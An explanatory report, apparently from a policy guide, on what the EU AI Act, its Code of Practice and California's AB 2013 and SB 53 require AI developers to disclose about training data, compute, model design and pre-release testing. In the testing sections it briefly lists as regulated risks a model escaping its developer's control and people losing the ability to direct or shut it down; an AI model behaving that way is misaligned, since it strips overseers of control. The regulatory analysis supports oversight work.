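Under the rule, a developer could use Books3, the pirated collection in which many authors found their work, without naming it. Its 196,000 books would come to roughly 25 billion tokens, or 0.25% of 10 trillion. A developer that downloaded Books3 as a separate dataset would have to name it only if all the developer's public text came to less than about 850 billion tokens. Five million pirated books would come to some 650 billion tokens and easily pass the threshold, provided that the pirate library counted as a public dataset.

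For the datasets below 3%, the developer writes a general description, which could mention whether they contain personal or copyrighted material. If the developer used only part of a large dataset, it describes in general terms how it chose that part. This matters a lot for Common Crawl, since developers usually discard most of it. Common Crawl publishes an index, so a website's owner can check whether the archive contains the site, but not whether the developer kept the site after filtering.

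### Licensed data and other private data

If a developer has bought licences from copyright owners or their representatives, it ticks "yes" and marks the types of data concerned. It doesn't have to name the sellers or give amounts, dates or terms. The European Commission's reason is that the rightsholders signed the agreements, so they already know about them. A list of suppliers would also be useful to competitors.

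This reasoning works well for a newspaper that negotiated its own deal, but less well for a writer whose publisher or collecting society signed on her behalf, perhaps as part of a bundle of thousands of titles. Some people who want the information aren't parties to the contract at all. A rival developer, for example, can't tell from a ticked box whether an exclusive licence has shut it out of an archive, which was one of the California scholars' reasons for asking about data. The light treatment does have the advantage of giving developers a small incentive to pay for licences.

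Developers also get private data from brokers and closed databases without a licence from the rightsholders. They must name the main datasets of this kind only if the dataset or its use is already "publicly known", which the Commission doesn't define. Otherwise they describe the contents in general terms, including the type of data, the languages and whether there is personal or copyrighted material. The Commission's argument about licences doesn't apply here, since the rightsholders signed nothing and may not know their material is being used. Only the argument about trade secrets is left to justify letting developers withhold the names.

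### Scraped data

The longest set of questions concerns material that the developer, or someone working for it, copied from the web. The developer names its crawlers and explains their purpose. It gives the months in which collection started and ended, and describes the kinds of site involved, such as news, forums or government portals. It also describes how its crawlers handled paywalls, passwords and robots.txt files, which list the pages that a site's owner doesn't want crawled. The crawler's name is useful because a site's owner can search the server's logs for it.

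The developer then ranks all the domains from which it used content by the amount it took from each, and lists the top 10% in the form "example.com". Small and medium-sized firms list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.

A large firm that used 2 million domains would therefore list 200,000. A small firm with the same data would list only 1,000, because that fixed figure is lower than 5% of its domains (100,000). The fixed figure applies to any small firm that used more than 20,000 domains, which would not be many for a web crawl. EU law defines small and medium-sized firms mainly by staff and turnover, so a start-up with 100 employees and a lot of investor funding could train a large model and still list only 1,000 domains.

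A ranking by size favours the owners of big sites. Even someone who blogs on a big hosting platform may see its domain on the list without learning whether the developer used her blog, because the developer doesn't have to list individual pages or say how much it took from each site.

The Commission recommends that developers voluntarily tell rightsholders, on request, whether they scraped a domain that isn't on the list. The duty to list domains doesn't extend to Common Crawl, which is a little strange. A developer that crawls a million sites itself must list 100,000 of them, but one that downloads the same pages from Common Crawl only has to name the archive.

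### User data, synthetic data and the rest

The questions about user data are brief. The developer says whether it trained on people's interactions with the model, and whether it trained on data from its other services, such as email or a social network. If it used data from other services, it describes those services and marks the types of data. It doesn't have to say how many people were involved, when it collected the data, or whether they could refuse. Blankvoort and colleagues drew up 242 points for assessing a published summary, of which 46 concern scraped data and only 14 user data.

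Synthetic data are data that another AI model produced. The developer has to name that model only if it is on the market. This rule also covers post-training in which one model rates another's answers, but not the use of AI to clean data or caption images.

If a developer trains on synthetic data from a model that is not on the market, including one of its own, it must give a general description of that model, including its training data where rightsholders need that information. The Commission wanted to stop developers from using synthetic data to avoid the other questions. Without this rule, a developer could train a private model on pirated books, use it to generate several billion pages, train the public model on those pages and report only synthetic data.

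The final category covers all other data, which the developer describes briefly in its own words. It includes answers and ratings from paid workers, and material from offline sources. Anthropic, for instance, bought millions of print books in 2024, cut off their bindings and scanned the pages, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. A developer that trained on such scans would describe them here but wouldn't have to list the titles.

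### Copyright opt-outs and illegal content

EU copyright law lets companies copy works for text and data mining, which means analysing large amounts of material by computer, if they have lawful access to those works. Copyright owners can opt out by reserving their rights. In the template's last section, developers describe how they identified and respected these reservations, including the technical signals they honoured. If they got a dataset from a third party, they describe the signals that the third party honoured. They also state whether they have signed the EU's Code of Practice, which includes commitments on opt-outs.

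In answering these questions, a developer describes its methods but needn't report results, such as how many sites had opted out or how many works it removed. A publisher that opted out in June 2024 can at least compare that date with the crawling period, and complain if the developer ignored the opt-out signal the publisher used.

Developers also describe in general terms what they did to keep illegal material out of the data. They might mention lists of blocked sites, keyword filters or programs that classify images. The Commission is particularly concerned with child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and unauthorised copies. Developers don't have to reveal the details of their filters or how much they caught.

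A developer that trained on LAION-5B would have named it and perhaps mentioned LAION's safety scores, but neither disclosure would have exposed the abuse images in the dataset. If the developer had also disclosed that it never compared the images with the fingerprints of known abuse material, an expert would have had a good reason to start looking.

### What regulators can learn in addition

Developers keep a second, more precise account of their data for regulators. The EU's Code of Practice sets it out in the Model Documentation Form, which Oliver and Bommasani introduce in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter*. Signatories can use the form or record the same information in another way. The AI Act's exemption for open-source models applies to this account.

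The difference is clearest for dataset size. On the form, developers give the number of data points, such as tokens or images, separately for training, testing and validation (the checks that engineers run during development). The AI Office can obtain these numbers to at least two significant figures, and national authorities to at least one. A developer that trained on 14 trillion tokens would tick "more than 10 trillion" in its public disclosure, report 1 × 10^13 to a national authority and report 1.4 × 10^13 to the AI Office.

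Four written answers are also for regulators alone, and the form suggests a length for each:

- How the developer obtained and selected the data, how people or programs annotated them, and how it generated any synthetic data (300 words). For third-party data, this includes how the developer got the rights, unless the public summary already explains it.
- The scope of the data, for instance the subjects, regions and languages they cover (200 words).
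- Any methods for detecting unsuitable sources, including illegal content, intimate images published without consent, and personal data that the developer couldn't lawfully process (400 words).
- Any methods for dealing with identifiable biases in the data (200 words).

Developers must give both regulators and downstream developers another 300 words on curation, meaning how they cleaned and transformed the data. Downstream developers also learn the types of data and which of the template's broad categories the data came from.

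Four hundred words is little space to describe the methods a company used to check trillions of tokens. The wording also allows a developer to answer that it used no such methods, which would be useful for a regulator to know. The AI Office can ask for more, but it has to request even the form, because developers don't submit it automatically. A regulator can't tell from the number of test items whether test questions also appeared in the training data, which affects how far anyone can trust the scores.

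### California's list

California's AB 2013 covers much of the same ground in about a page. AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024) reproduces the original act, and a 2025 amendment corrected its grammar without changing the list. A developer must publish on its website a "high-level summary" of its datasets, including:

1. their sources or owners;
2. how they serve the system's intended purpose;
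3. the number of data points, for which a general range will do;
4. the types of data points, or the types of labels if the data have labels;
5. whether they include anything under copyright, trademark or patent, or are entirely in the public domain;
6. whether the developer bought or licensed them;
7. whether they include personal information;
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information, which describes groups of consumers and not identifiable people;
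9. whether the developer cleaned or changed them, and why;
10. when the data were collected, and whether collection continues;
11. when the developer first used them;
12. whether the developer used synthetic data.

The law covers systems released as far back as 1 January 2022. It also applies to anyone who substantially modifies a system for public use, including by fine-tuning (training an existing model a little further on new data), so many downstream developers must publish their own documentation. Systems whose only purpose is security or flying aircraft are exempt, as are defence systems available only to federal bodies. The statute defines training to include testing and validation, so developers should also describe their test data, whereas the EU's public summary covers only training data.

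The main uncertainty is how much detail a "high-level summary" needs. The law doesn't define the term, as Crowell & Moring's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* points out. The law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup says an earlier draft would have required a description of each dataset. It doubts that one summary covering all the datasets fits the law's purpose, and asks whether a list of sources would be enough if readers couldn't tell who supplied which dataset. The EU's thresholds may be arbitrary, but a developer can work out whether it is above or below them.

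California's wording could be stricter on private data. It makes no exception for licensed or secret datasets, so a strict reading of "sources or owners" would require developers to name the newspaper groups and data brokers that the EU lets them leave out. A looser reading would let them write only "licensed news content". The courts may have to decide which reading is correct, if the law survives a challenge from Elon Musk's company xAI.

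California asks developers directly whether their datasets contain personal data. Nearly every developer of a language model will have to answer "yes", because almost any large collection of web text contains names and contact details. The EU has no such general question, but it does ask about user data, and those answers are more informative because they show whether a company trained on its own customers' conversations. California asks for more information about dates. The EU asks for the period of the developer's own crawling and the month in which it last acquired any data, while California asks for the collection period for the datasets generally and the date they were first used. The date of first use could show, for example, that a developer began training on an archive before it had a licence.

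Neither regime requires developers to list individual works. The European Commission argues that such a list would go beyond the "summary" that the AI Act calls for. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, a copyright owner in the state can find out whether a developer used a particular work only by suing.

Another California bill, AB 412, would have changed that. Under its June 2026 version, a copyright owner could send a developer the registration numbers of her works. The developer would have 30 days to search its records for copies, including cropped or reformatted ones, and tell her which it had found. After that, it could face a penalty of $1,000 for each day it failed to answer.

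Opponents said developers couldn't do this. Techdirt's *California’s AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) argued that the version of the bill it reviewed demanded information that often didn't exist. The objection seems too strong as a general claim, since Alex Reisner matched most of Books3 to titles on his own. It is stronger for pictures, because a registration number doesn't show what a drawing looks like, and the bill said that owners need not supply a copy good enough to train on. Developers could perhaps have asked for a small or degraded copy and searched for images resembling it. The question is now moot because a committee held the bill back on 13 August 2026, according to the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2026).

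### One model under both laws

Suppose a large company releases a text model called Tern, trained on 14 trillion tokens, of which 8 trillion come from public datasets. The EU's threshold is 3% of the public data, or 240 billion tokens.

| Source of Tern's data | Tokens | What the EU summary must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, after filtering | 6 trillion | Name, link and general approach to filtering |
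| Public archive of computer code | 1.5 trillion | Name and link |
| Public collection of scientific papers | 300 billion | Name and link |
| Public collection of books | 100 billion | General description |
| Several small public datasets | 100 billion | General description |
| A news group's archive, under licence | 200 billion | "Yes" to licensed data, and "text" |
| Forum posts from a little-known data broker | 300 billion | General description |
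| The company's own crawl of 2 million domains | 4 trillion | Crawler, behaviour, dates, kinds of site and 200,000 domains |
| Conversations with the company's chatbot | 100 billion | "Yes" to user data, and a description of the service |
| Output of a rival's model and an unreleased one | 1.3 trillion | The rival model's name, and a description of the other |
| Scanned print books and paid workers' answers | 100 billion | Short account in the company's own words |

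The amounts in the middle column stay private. The public learns only that the total exceeds 10 trillion tokens.

In California, the company could probably fit its documentation on one page. It would list its sources, either by name or in general terms, and explain that they help Tern write and answer questions. It would give the size as "trillions of tokens" and say that the data include copyrighted works, personal information and some licensed material. It would also say that it removed duplicates and spam to improve quality. It would give the collection period as 2019 to 2026 and the date of first use as 2025. It would have to disclose that it used synthetic data, but not that a rival's model produced some of them.

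A novelist whose book is in the public collection could learn from the EU summary that Tern's data include fiction and that the company scanned print books. If she has a website, she could look for its domain in the summary. She couldn't find out whether the company had used her novel, because the collection is so small that the company doesn't have to name it. The Commission's voluntary arrangement for enquiries wouldn't help, since it covers web domains. California's page might name the collection if the company read the law strictly, and she could then try to get a copy and search it. If the company read the law loosely, she would learn only that Tern's data include copyrighted works.

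A data protection authority would do better. It would learn from the EU summary that the company trained on conversations with its chatbot, when the company's crawler was active, and which large forums it copied. The authority could ask whether the company had told its users. The description of the broker's forum posts should indicate that they contain personal data, although the broker might be named only in the California summary. The summaries wouldn't reveal how many people were affected or the company's legal grounds for using their data, but the authority can demand those answers under data protection law, so even a vague summary is useful as a reason to open a case.

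A downstream developer that wants to sell a tool for summarising tenancy agreements in Slovenia would learn from the EU summary that Tern's data include Slovene text and legal documents. It could also count the addresses ending in ".si" among the 200,000 domains to estimate roughly how much of the Slovene web the company had crawled. It would learn from the Model Documentation Form how the company cleaned the data, but the form's account of their subjects, regions and languages goes only to regulators. The developer could ask for more, and if the company has signed the Code of Practice, it must normally supply within 14 days what the developer needs to understand Tern's abilities and limits. The developer would still be wise to test Tern on a few hundred real agreements. If it fine-tuned Tern on those agreements and offered the tool to the public in California, it would have to publish its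 own AB 2013 summary.

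## What must developers say about computing power, energy and model design?

Several laws use a model's training compute to decide which developers have duties, so developers need a way to calculate it, ideally before training begins.

### Estimating training compute

For a language model that uses all its parameters on every token, a simple rule gives a good estimate:

FLOP = 6 × parameters × training tokens

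To predict a token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. Suppose that the company behind the imaginary Tern builds a successor with 200 billion parameters and trains it on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also describe a method based on hardware. The developer multiplies the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the average share of that speed they achieved. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations per second. At half that speed, 10,000 H100s would take about six weeks to train Tern's successor.

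Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the first rule greatly overestimates their compute if the developer enters the total. The hardware method works for any design, but the developer has to know how busy its chips were. The Commission accepts either method, provided the developer believes its estimate is accurate to within 30%. A developer that honestly estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP may therefore have used slightly more than 10^25, the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

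The compute total includes post-training and the generation of private synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 answers and trains on the best 10, it counts the compute for all 100. It doesn't have to count evaluations, red teaming, failed experiments, or the training of a larger model that it distilled into a smaller one. A company could therefore train a large model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, distill it into a small one with another 5 × 10^24, and sell only the small one. The small model would stay below the EU's threshold even though much of its ability came from the large one.

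### Who is covered

| Training compute | Where the line applies | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^23 FLOP | EU guidelines, for models that generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video | The Commission normally treats the model as general-purpose |
| Above 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | The law presumes systemic risk, and the developer must notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risks |
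| Above 10^26 operations | California's SB 53, and the federal bill H.R. 8094 | The developer has disclosure duties under SB 53, and would have them under the bill |

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, so it would count as a general-purpose model today. Tern's successor would count as a systemic-risk model in the EU, but it used less than a fifth of the compute needed to meet the American threshold.

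The lowest compute threshold is only a rule of thumb. A model that only transcribes speech isn't general-purpose, even at 10^24 FLOP. Parameter count alone doesn't determine whether a model crosses the threshold. The Commission calculated that one model with 3.8 billion parameters took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below the threshold. Another with only 600 million took 1.3 × 10^23, which is above it, because its developer used eleven times as much data.

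A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10^25 FLOP of training compute or learning that it will. Developers reserve chips well in advance, so they may have to give notice before training starts. A developer can contest the classification by arguing that its model isn't among the most advanced, for instance by submitting benchmark results, but its duties continue while the Commission decides. It can't contest the classification by arguing that its safeguards make the model safe.

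American legislators have added tests that don't depend on compute. SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for developers that pass 10^26 operations and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A start-up that has raised billions but sold little would have only the lighter duties. H.R. 8094 would cover any foundation model with 10 million monthly users, so it could cover Tern's successor despite that model's modest compute. Counting users makes sense because a fault in a popular model affects more people, however little compute its training took. The bill's compute test, in the text published by the U.S. House of Representatives, includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the kind of post-training in which a model earns rewards for good answers.

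### What developers put on the Model Documentation Form

The EU AI Act's *Annex XI* requires developers to document their models' architecture, number of parameters, design, training compute, training time and energy use. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* turns this into specific items on the Model Documentation Form, with less detail for some readers than for others:

| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream developers |
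|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | About 20 words | Same | Same |
| Number of parameters | Two significant figures | One of eight size bands | Same band |
| Main features of the model's design, with reasons | About 100 words | Same | Nothing |
| Training stages and methods, and what the model is designed to optimise for | About 400 words | Same | Nothing |
| Reasons for key choices in training | About 200 words | Same | Nothing |
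| Training time | Calendar days, and days of use for each type of chip | One of four ranges, from under a month to over six months | Nothing |
| Training compute | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Nothing |
| Energy used in training | Megawatt-hours, to two significant figures | Same | Nothing |
| Compute for a set task after training | FLOP, to two significant figures | Same | Nothing |

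For Tern's successor, the AI Office could obtain the figure 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and a national authority would see 10^25. A downstream developer would learn that the model has between 100 and 500 billion parameters and, from the public summary, that the training text exceeded 10 trillion tokens. Together these figures imply at least 6 × 10^24 FLOP, assuming the model uses all its parameters on every token, so the developer couldn't tell from them whether training compute passed 10^25 FLOP.

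Most downstream developers don't need the compute figure, but a few do. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes a provider itself if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate that figure for a systemic-risk model, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP instead. For Tern's successor, non-disclosure by the original developer would then lower the threshold from 6 × 10^24 FLOP to about 3.3 × 10^24, so the company would take on a provider's duties after a smaller modification.

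The AI Office needs the compute figure to decide which developers have the extra duties, and it can check that figure against several other items. Training Tern's successor would take about 400,000 chip-days on H100s. If the AI Office assumed that the chips ran at half their peak speed, it would calculate 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, close to the developer's own estimate. If the two figures differed by a factor of five, the AI Office would have good reason to ask why.

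The written answers are more useful for predicting what a model can do. If a developer spent months rewarding a model for writing programs that pass automatic tests, a regulator might expect the model to be good at finding security flaws and ask for cybersecurity test results. The answers about the developer's reasons come closest to what Bovens means by accountability, because the developer has to justify its choices.

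Regulators ask for energy figures for environmental accounting. The 10,000 chips that trained Tern's successor, at about 700 watts each, would use roughly 7,100 megawatt-hours in six weeks, excluding cooling and the rest of the servers. About 2,000 European households use that much electricity in a year. A developer that rents its chips may enter "N/A" if the cloud company won't supply the information needed for an estimate, but it should explain what is missing.

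The Form reveals much less about energy used after release. Developers report the compute for a sample task, such as generating 100,000 tokens, because the total energy depends on the hardware and the number of users as well as the model. Tern's successor would need about 4 × 10^11 FLOP per token. If 100 million people each received 5,000 tokens a day, three months of use would take as much compute as training. A regulator couldn't work this out from the Form, since developers don't report how many tokens their models generate. Developers also don't report where the electricity came from, so a regulator couldn't estimate carbon emissions from the Form either. H.R. 8094 would require information on the computing power used to "operate" a model, which could provide a fuller account if the FTC interpreted that to mean actual use.

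### Does compute still track capability?

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, defends compute as the best early indicator available. Developers can estimate it before there is a model to test. It also costs a lot of money, so a high threshold mostly affects companies that can afford to comply. And models trained with more compute have usually predicted text better, with improvements regular enough for engineers to forecast.

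Fixed compute thresholds become less reliable as developers learn to do more with the same compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 2 to 22 months. Growth in compute had still contributed more to progress than better methods had. But if the compute needed halves every eight months, a developer could match a 10^25 FLOP model three years later with less than 5 × 10^23 FLOP, far below the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

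Much of this efficiency may come from better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with different combinations of datasets and training recipes from 2019 to 2025. The newer data made training 12 times as efficient, while the newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest models used a millionth of the compute at the EU's threshold, so the proportions may differ for large models. If the proportions hold at that scale, a regulator trying to predict a model's capabilities could learn more from the Form's answers on data curation than from the twenty words on architecture.

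Falling compute requirements are a reason to lower the threshold, but Erben and colleagues recommended raising it to 10^26 FLOP because the current one would catch many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. They would use compute to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which a regulator could realistically examine. This seems right if the AI Office has few staff, but it would miss some efficient models with dangerous abilities. The Commission can individually classify such a model as posing a systemic risk, if it finds out about the model in time.

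Post-training complicates the matter further. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on post-training, mostly to improve its reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Yet according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), GPT-4o scored 127 for capability and o3 scored 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. The rule of six operations per parameter per token would miss most of that difference if the developer entered only its pretraining tokens. The EU's total should capture more of it, because developers must also count post-training compute.

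Neither figure includes the compute a model uses while answering. A reasoning model may generate thousands of tokens working through a hard problem before it replies, and it can often do better if the user pays for more. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has suggested that models also differ in how well they use the extra tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The sample task on the Form can't show this difference, because it measures how much compute the tokens use and not how much they improve the answer.

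*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes that developers compare pretraining loss directly. It publishes OpenAI's own record and argues that the benefit of a shared measure outweighs the disadvantage of informing competitors. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses this record for METR. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

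This might mean that a unit of compute now produces a much better model, in which case thresholds set in 2023 are badly out of date. But gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, gives the more ordinary explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once while also using more compute. If so, compute may still explain a good part of the jump. The AI Office could help settle the question, since it can request the training compute of the models OpenAI sells in Europe and compare it with the published losses.

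Loss has its own problems as a regulatory measure. Replying for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that loss is good for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining but leaves out reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's pretraining hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, while its models improved a great deal. Companies also divide text into tokens differently, so their losses are hard to compare, whereas FLOP are the same everywhere. Compute is still a reasonable way to choose which developers to question, but regulators need test results to judge what a particular model can do.

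### Data workers and AI researchers

People paid to write and rate answers strongly influence how a model behaves, but developers have to disclose very little about them. The Form covers how developers annotated their data, and California's AB 2013 covers the types of labels, but neither requires details about the people who did the work. H.R. 8094 doesn't mention these workers.

A developer can therefore comply without disclosing how many people it employed, in which countries, or what it paid them. The public learned from a January 2023 report in *Time* that Kenyan workers had earned less than $2 an hour labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI, through the contractor Sama. The 100 indicators that Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues proposed for transparency reports do include wages, location and labour protections. Labour inspectors, unions, and companies that check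 working conditions at their suppliers could use that information.

Developers also use AI to build their next models. EU law requires them to disclose the use of synthetic data, but not the use of AI agents to write training code or run experiments. In October 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that companies report how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). A regulator could use such reports to anticipate capability growing faster than compute, and to see how much people still supervise the work.

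It would be hard to agree on what developers should report about AI's effect on research productivity. Anthropic's contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI, and in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that this implies AI has more than doubled individual researchers' productivity. METR (2026) also cites two self-reported estimates, about fourfold from the system card for Anthropic's Mythos Preview and about twofold from a METR study. Both source reports urge caution about these estimates. Unless the law specified a method, a company could choose whichever figure suited it. Simpler facts might be more reliable, such as the share of experiments that AI agents designed and whether a person approved each large training run.

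The EU's rules let developers leave out compute used for exploratory research that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans". If AI agents run the experiments and apply the lessons themselves, the exclusion doesn't literally cover that research, and the developer might have to count the compute. The Commission probably didn't intend this when it wrote the guidelines in 2025, but it has said that the list of exclusions may change as the technology does.

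## What must developers report about testing before release?

In the EU, a developer's duty to report test results depends mainly on whether its model poses systemic risk. The developer of an ordinary general-purpose model may have to keep its results on file, but the official form has no space for them.

### The missing field in the EU's form

Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, the documentation must cover the model, "including its training and testing process and the results of its evaluation". Yet the Commission's *Model Documentation Form* has fields for the size, origin and character of the test data and none for the scores. A developer could report that it tested a model on 200,000 questions without revealing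 how many the model answered correctly.

The gap comes from Annex XI of the EU AI Act, which sets the minimum contents of the documentation. Section 1 of the annex applies to all developers and mentions testing only in connection with data. Section 2 applies only to developers of systemic-risk models and requires a detailed description of their evaluations, with results. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* bases the form in its transparency chapter on Section 1 and leaves Section 2 to a separate chapter on safety and security.

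The form therefore matches the annex but may not satisfy Article 53. The annex is only a minimum, and the article itself mentions evaluation results, so on a literal reading every developer must document them. A developer could reply that legislators put results in Section 2 because they wanted them only for the most capable models, and that Section 2 would otherwise be partly redundant. The literal reading seems slightly stronger. Signatories of the Code also accept that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, and the AI Office can ask them for information beyond the form, so a cautious developer would keep its evaluation results.

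Downstream developers get no scores from the form either, so they have to ask for them or run their own tests.

### The tests behind a systemic-risk model

Under Section 2 of the annex, the developer of a systemic-risk model must describe its evaluation methods and results in detail, including its criteria, its metrics, and how it looked for limitations. Where applicable, it must also describe its red teaming, any fine-tuning, and how the software components around the model fit together.

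The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* turns this into a procedure. A developer that doesn't sign the Code has to show the Commission another adequate way of complying. Signatories must assess four dangers for every systemic-risk model:

- The model could help someone carry out a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, or cause such an accident.
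- People could lose the ability to direct, change or shut down the model.
- The model could enable large, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- Someone could use the model to manipulate the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

They must also look for other systemic risks, for example to public health or fundamental rights.

For each of the four dangers, the developer defines measurable levels of capability, called tiers, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. For cyberattacks, one tier might be the ability to break into a small, poorly defended network, and the next might be the ability to break into a large, well-defended one without human help. The developer then tests the model, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and allows a safety margin for errors. It may release the model only if it judges the risks acceptable.

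The Code therefore specifies the four main dangers, but the developer chooses the tiers, most of the tests and the standard for what is acceptable, and must justify those choices. Testers must try at least as hard to bring out a dangerous ability as the people who might misuse it would. They should have access to a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible, because a refusal can hide what the model can do. They also need enough time, and the Code gives 20 working days as suitable for most tests.

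The procedure applies to every major release decision, including decisions about significant updates. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers it far more demanding than industry practice at the time.

### What a Model Report contains

The developer presents its conclusions to the AI Office in a Safety and Security Model Report. Its main contents are:

- **The model.** The developer describes how it built the model, how it expects people to use it, and which versions it will offer. It also supplies the principles the model should follow, the topics it should refuse, and the system prompt, which is the set of standing instructions that the model receives before a user types anything.
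- **The decision.** The developer explains in detail why it considers the risks acceptable, what could make that explanation fail, and who influenced the decision to go ahead.
- **The tests.** The developer gives all results that bear on the systemic risks, explains how it ran and scored each test, and compares the scores with human performance where it can. It attaches at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test.
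- **The protections.** The developer describes its safeguards and their weaknesses, and how it protects the model's weights from theft.
- **The next six months.** The developer outlines how it plans to improve the model, including any use of other AI models to do so, and how future versions may differ.

The samples let the AI Office judge whether a low score reflects a weak model or a badly run test, and the Office can ask for more.

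The statement of what could make the explanation fail may be the most useful part for accountability. Suppose a developer writes that its model is safe because it can't complete a certain kind of cyberattack without an expert's help. If an amateur later uses the model to carry out such an attack, the AI Office can point to the condition the developer itself stated and ask how the developer responded. The developer must update the report if it has good reason to think its justification no longer holds.

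The developer must also update the report at least every six months if the model is among its most capable, with a few exceptions. If the developer deliberately changes the model in a way that requires a new report, such as by giving the model powerful new tools, it must finish the new assessment and report before releasing the change. Small and medium-sized firms may give less detail.

### When the AI Office receives it

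The developer must give the AI Office the report by the day it puts the model on the market. The developer can't redact anything unless national security law requires it. If the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith, the developer may send the full report up to 15 working days later. In the meantime, it must supply an interim version with its justification for release and any developments that change the wider risks.

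This means the public could have been using a model for three weeks before the AI Office saw the test results. The AI Office will already know the model is coming, because the developer has to notify the Commission about its training compute. It also receives the developer's safety framework, which describes the tiers and procedures, no later than about a week before launch. The Code requires the developer to look at the test results before release, but it doesn't guarantee the AI Office a chance to read them while the developer is still deciding.

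### Outside evaluators and publication

Developers must normally have both their own staff and independent evaluators test the model. The evaluators can't depend on the developer financially or take instructions from it about their conclusions. The developer chooses the evaluators and explains its choice in the report. It also attaches any reports the evaluators have written, subject to confidentiality agreements.

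A developer can skip outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when it searched early for evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 working days, and found nobody qualified. It must then treat the lack of outside testing as an additional uncertainty when it judges the risks. The second is when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The new model must score no higher than the earlier model on relevant benchmarks, within a small margin, and the developer must have no other reason to expect more risk.

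The earlier model can be one that was already on the market when the Code came out in July 2025, if the developer knows enough about it and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. A developer could therefore avoid outside testing of a modest new model by comparing it with one that never went through the Code's procedure. A new flagship is unlikely to qualify, because the developer will usually want it to outperform its earlier models.

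The public gets much less than the AI Office. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. A published summary of a Model Report must describe the results and safeguards in general terms, but the developer can remove commercially sensitive details or anything that would weaken its safeguards. Developers don't have to publish a summary for a "similarly safe or safer" model. The developer initially decides what is necessary, so two companies with similar models could publish quite different amounts.

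### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives the public a firmer right to a summary than the EU rules do, but gives the state government much less detail. Its heavier duties apply only to large developers, those above both the compute and the revenue threshold. Tern's successor would need a Model Report in the EU but nothing in California.

The tests concern "catastrophic risk", which the statute defines narrowly. A single incident would have to contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage. It would also have to involve a model that does one of the following:

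- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
- escapes the control of its developer or user.

This definition seems to exclude a cyberattack in which a criminal closely directs the model, but the EU's Code clearly covers that case. The statute also doesn't cover mass manipulation.

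A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it decides whether a model is dangerous, how it reduces the danger, and how it reviews the results when deciding whether to release the model. The framework also covers the developer's use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, its response to incidents, and the risks of using models internally. The law prescribes the topics and lets the developer choose the thresholds and tests, but the developer must comply with its own framework.

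A developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change. A company could therefore relax a threshold, release a model the next day, and explain the change weeks later. It would still have to publish its risk summary by the time of the release, and the summary would probably make little sense without the new threshold.

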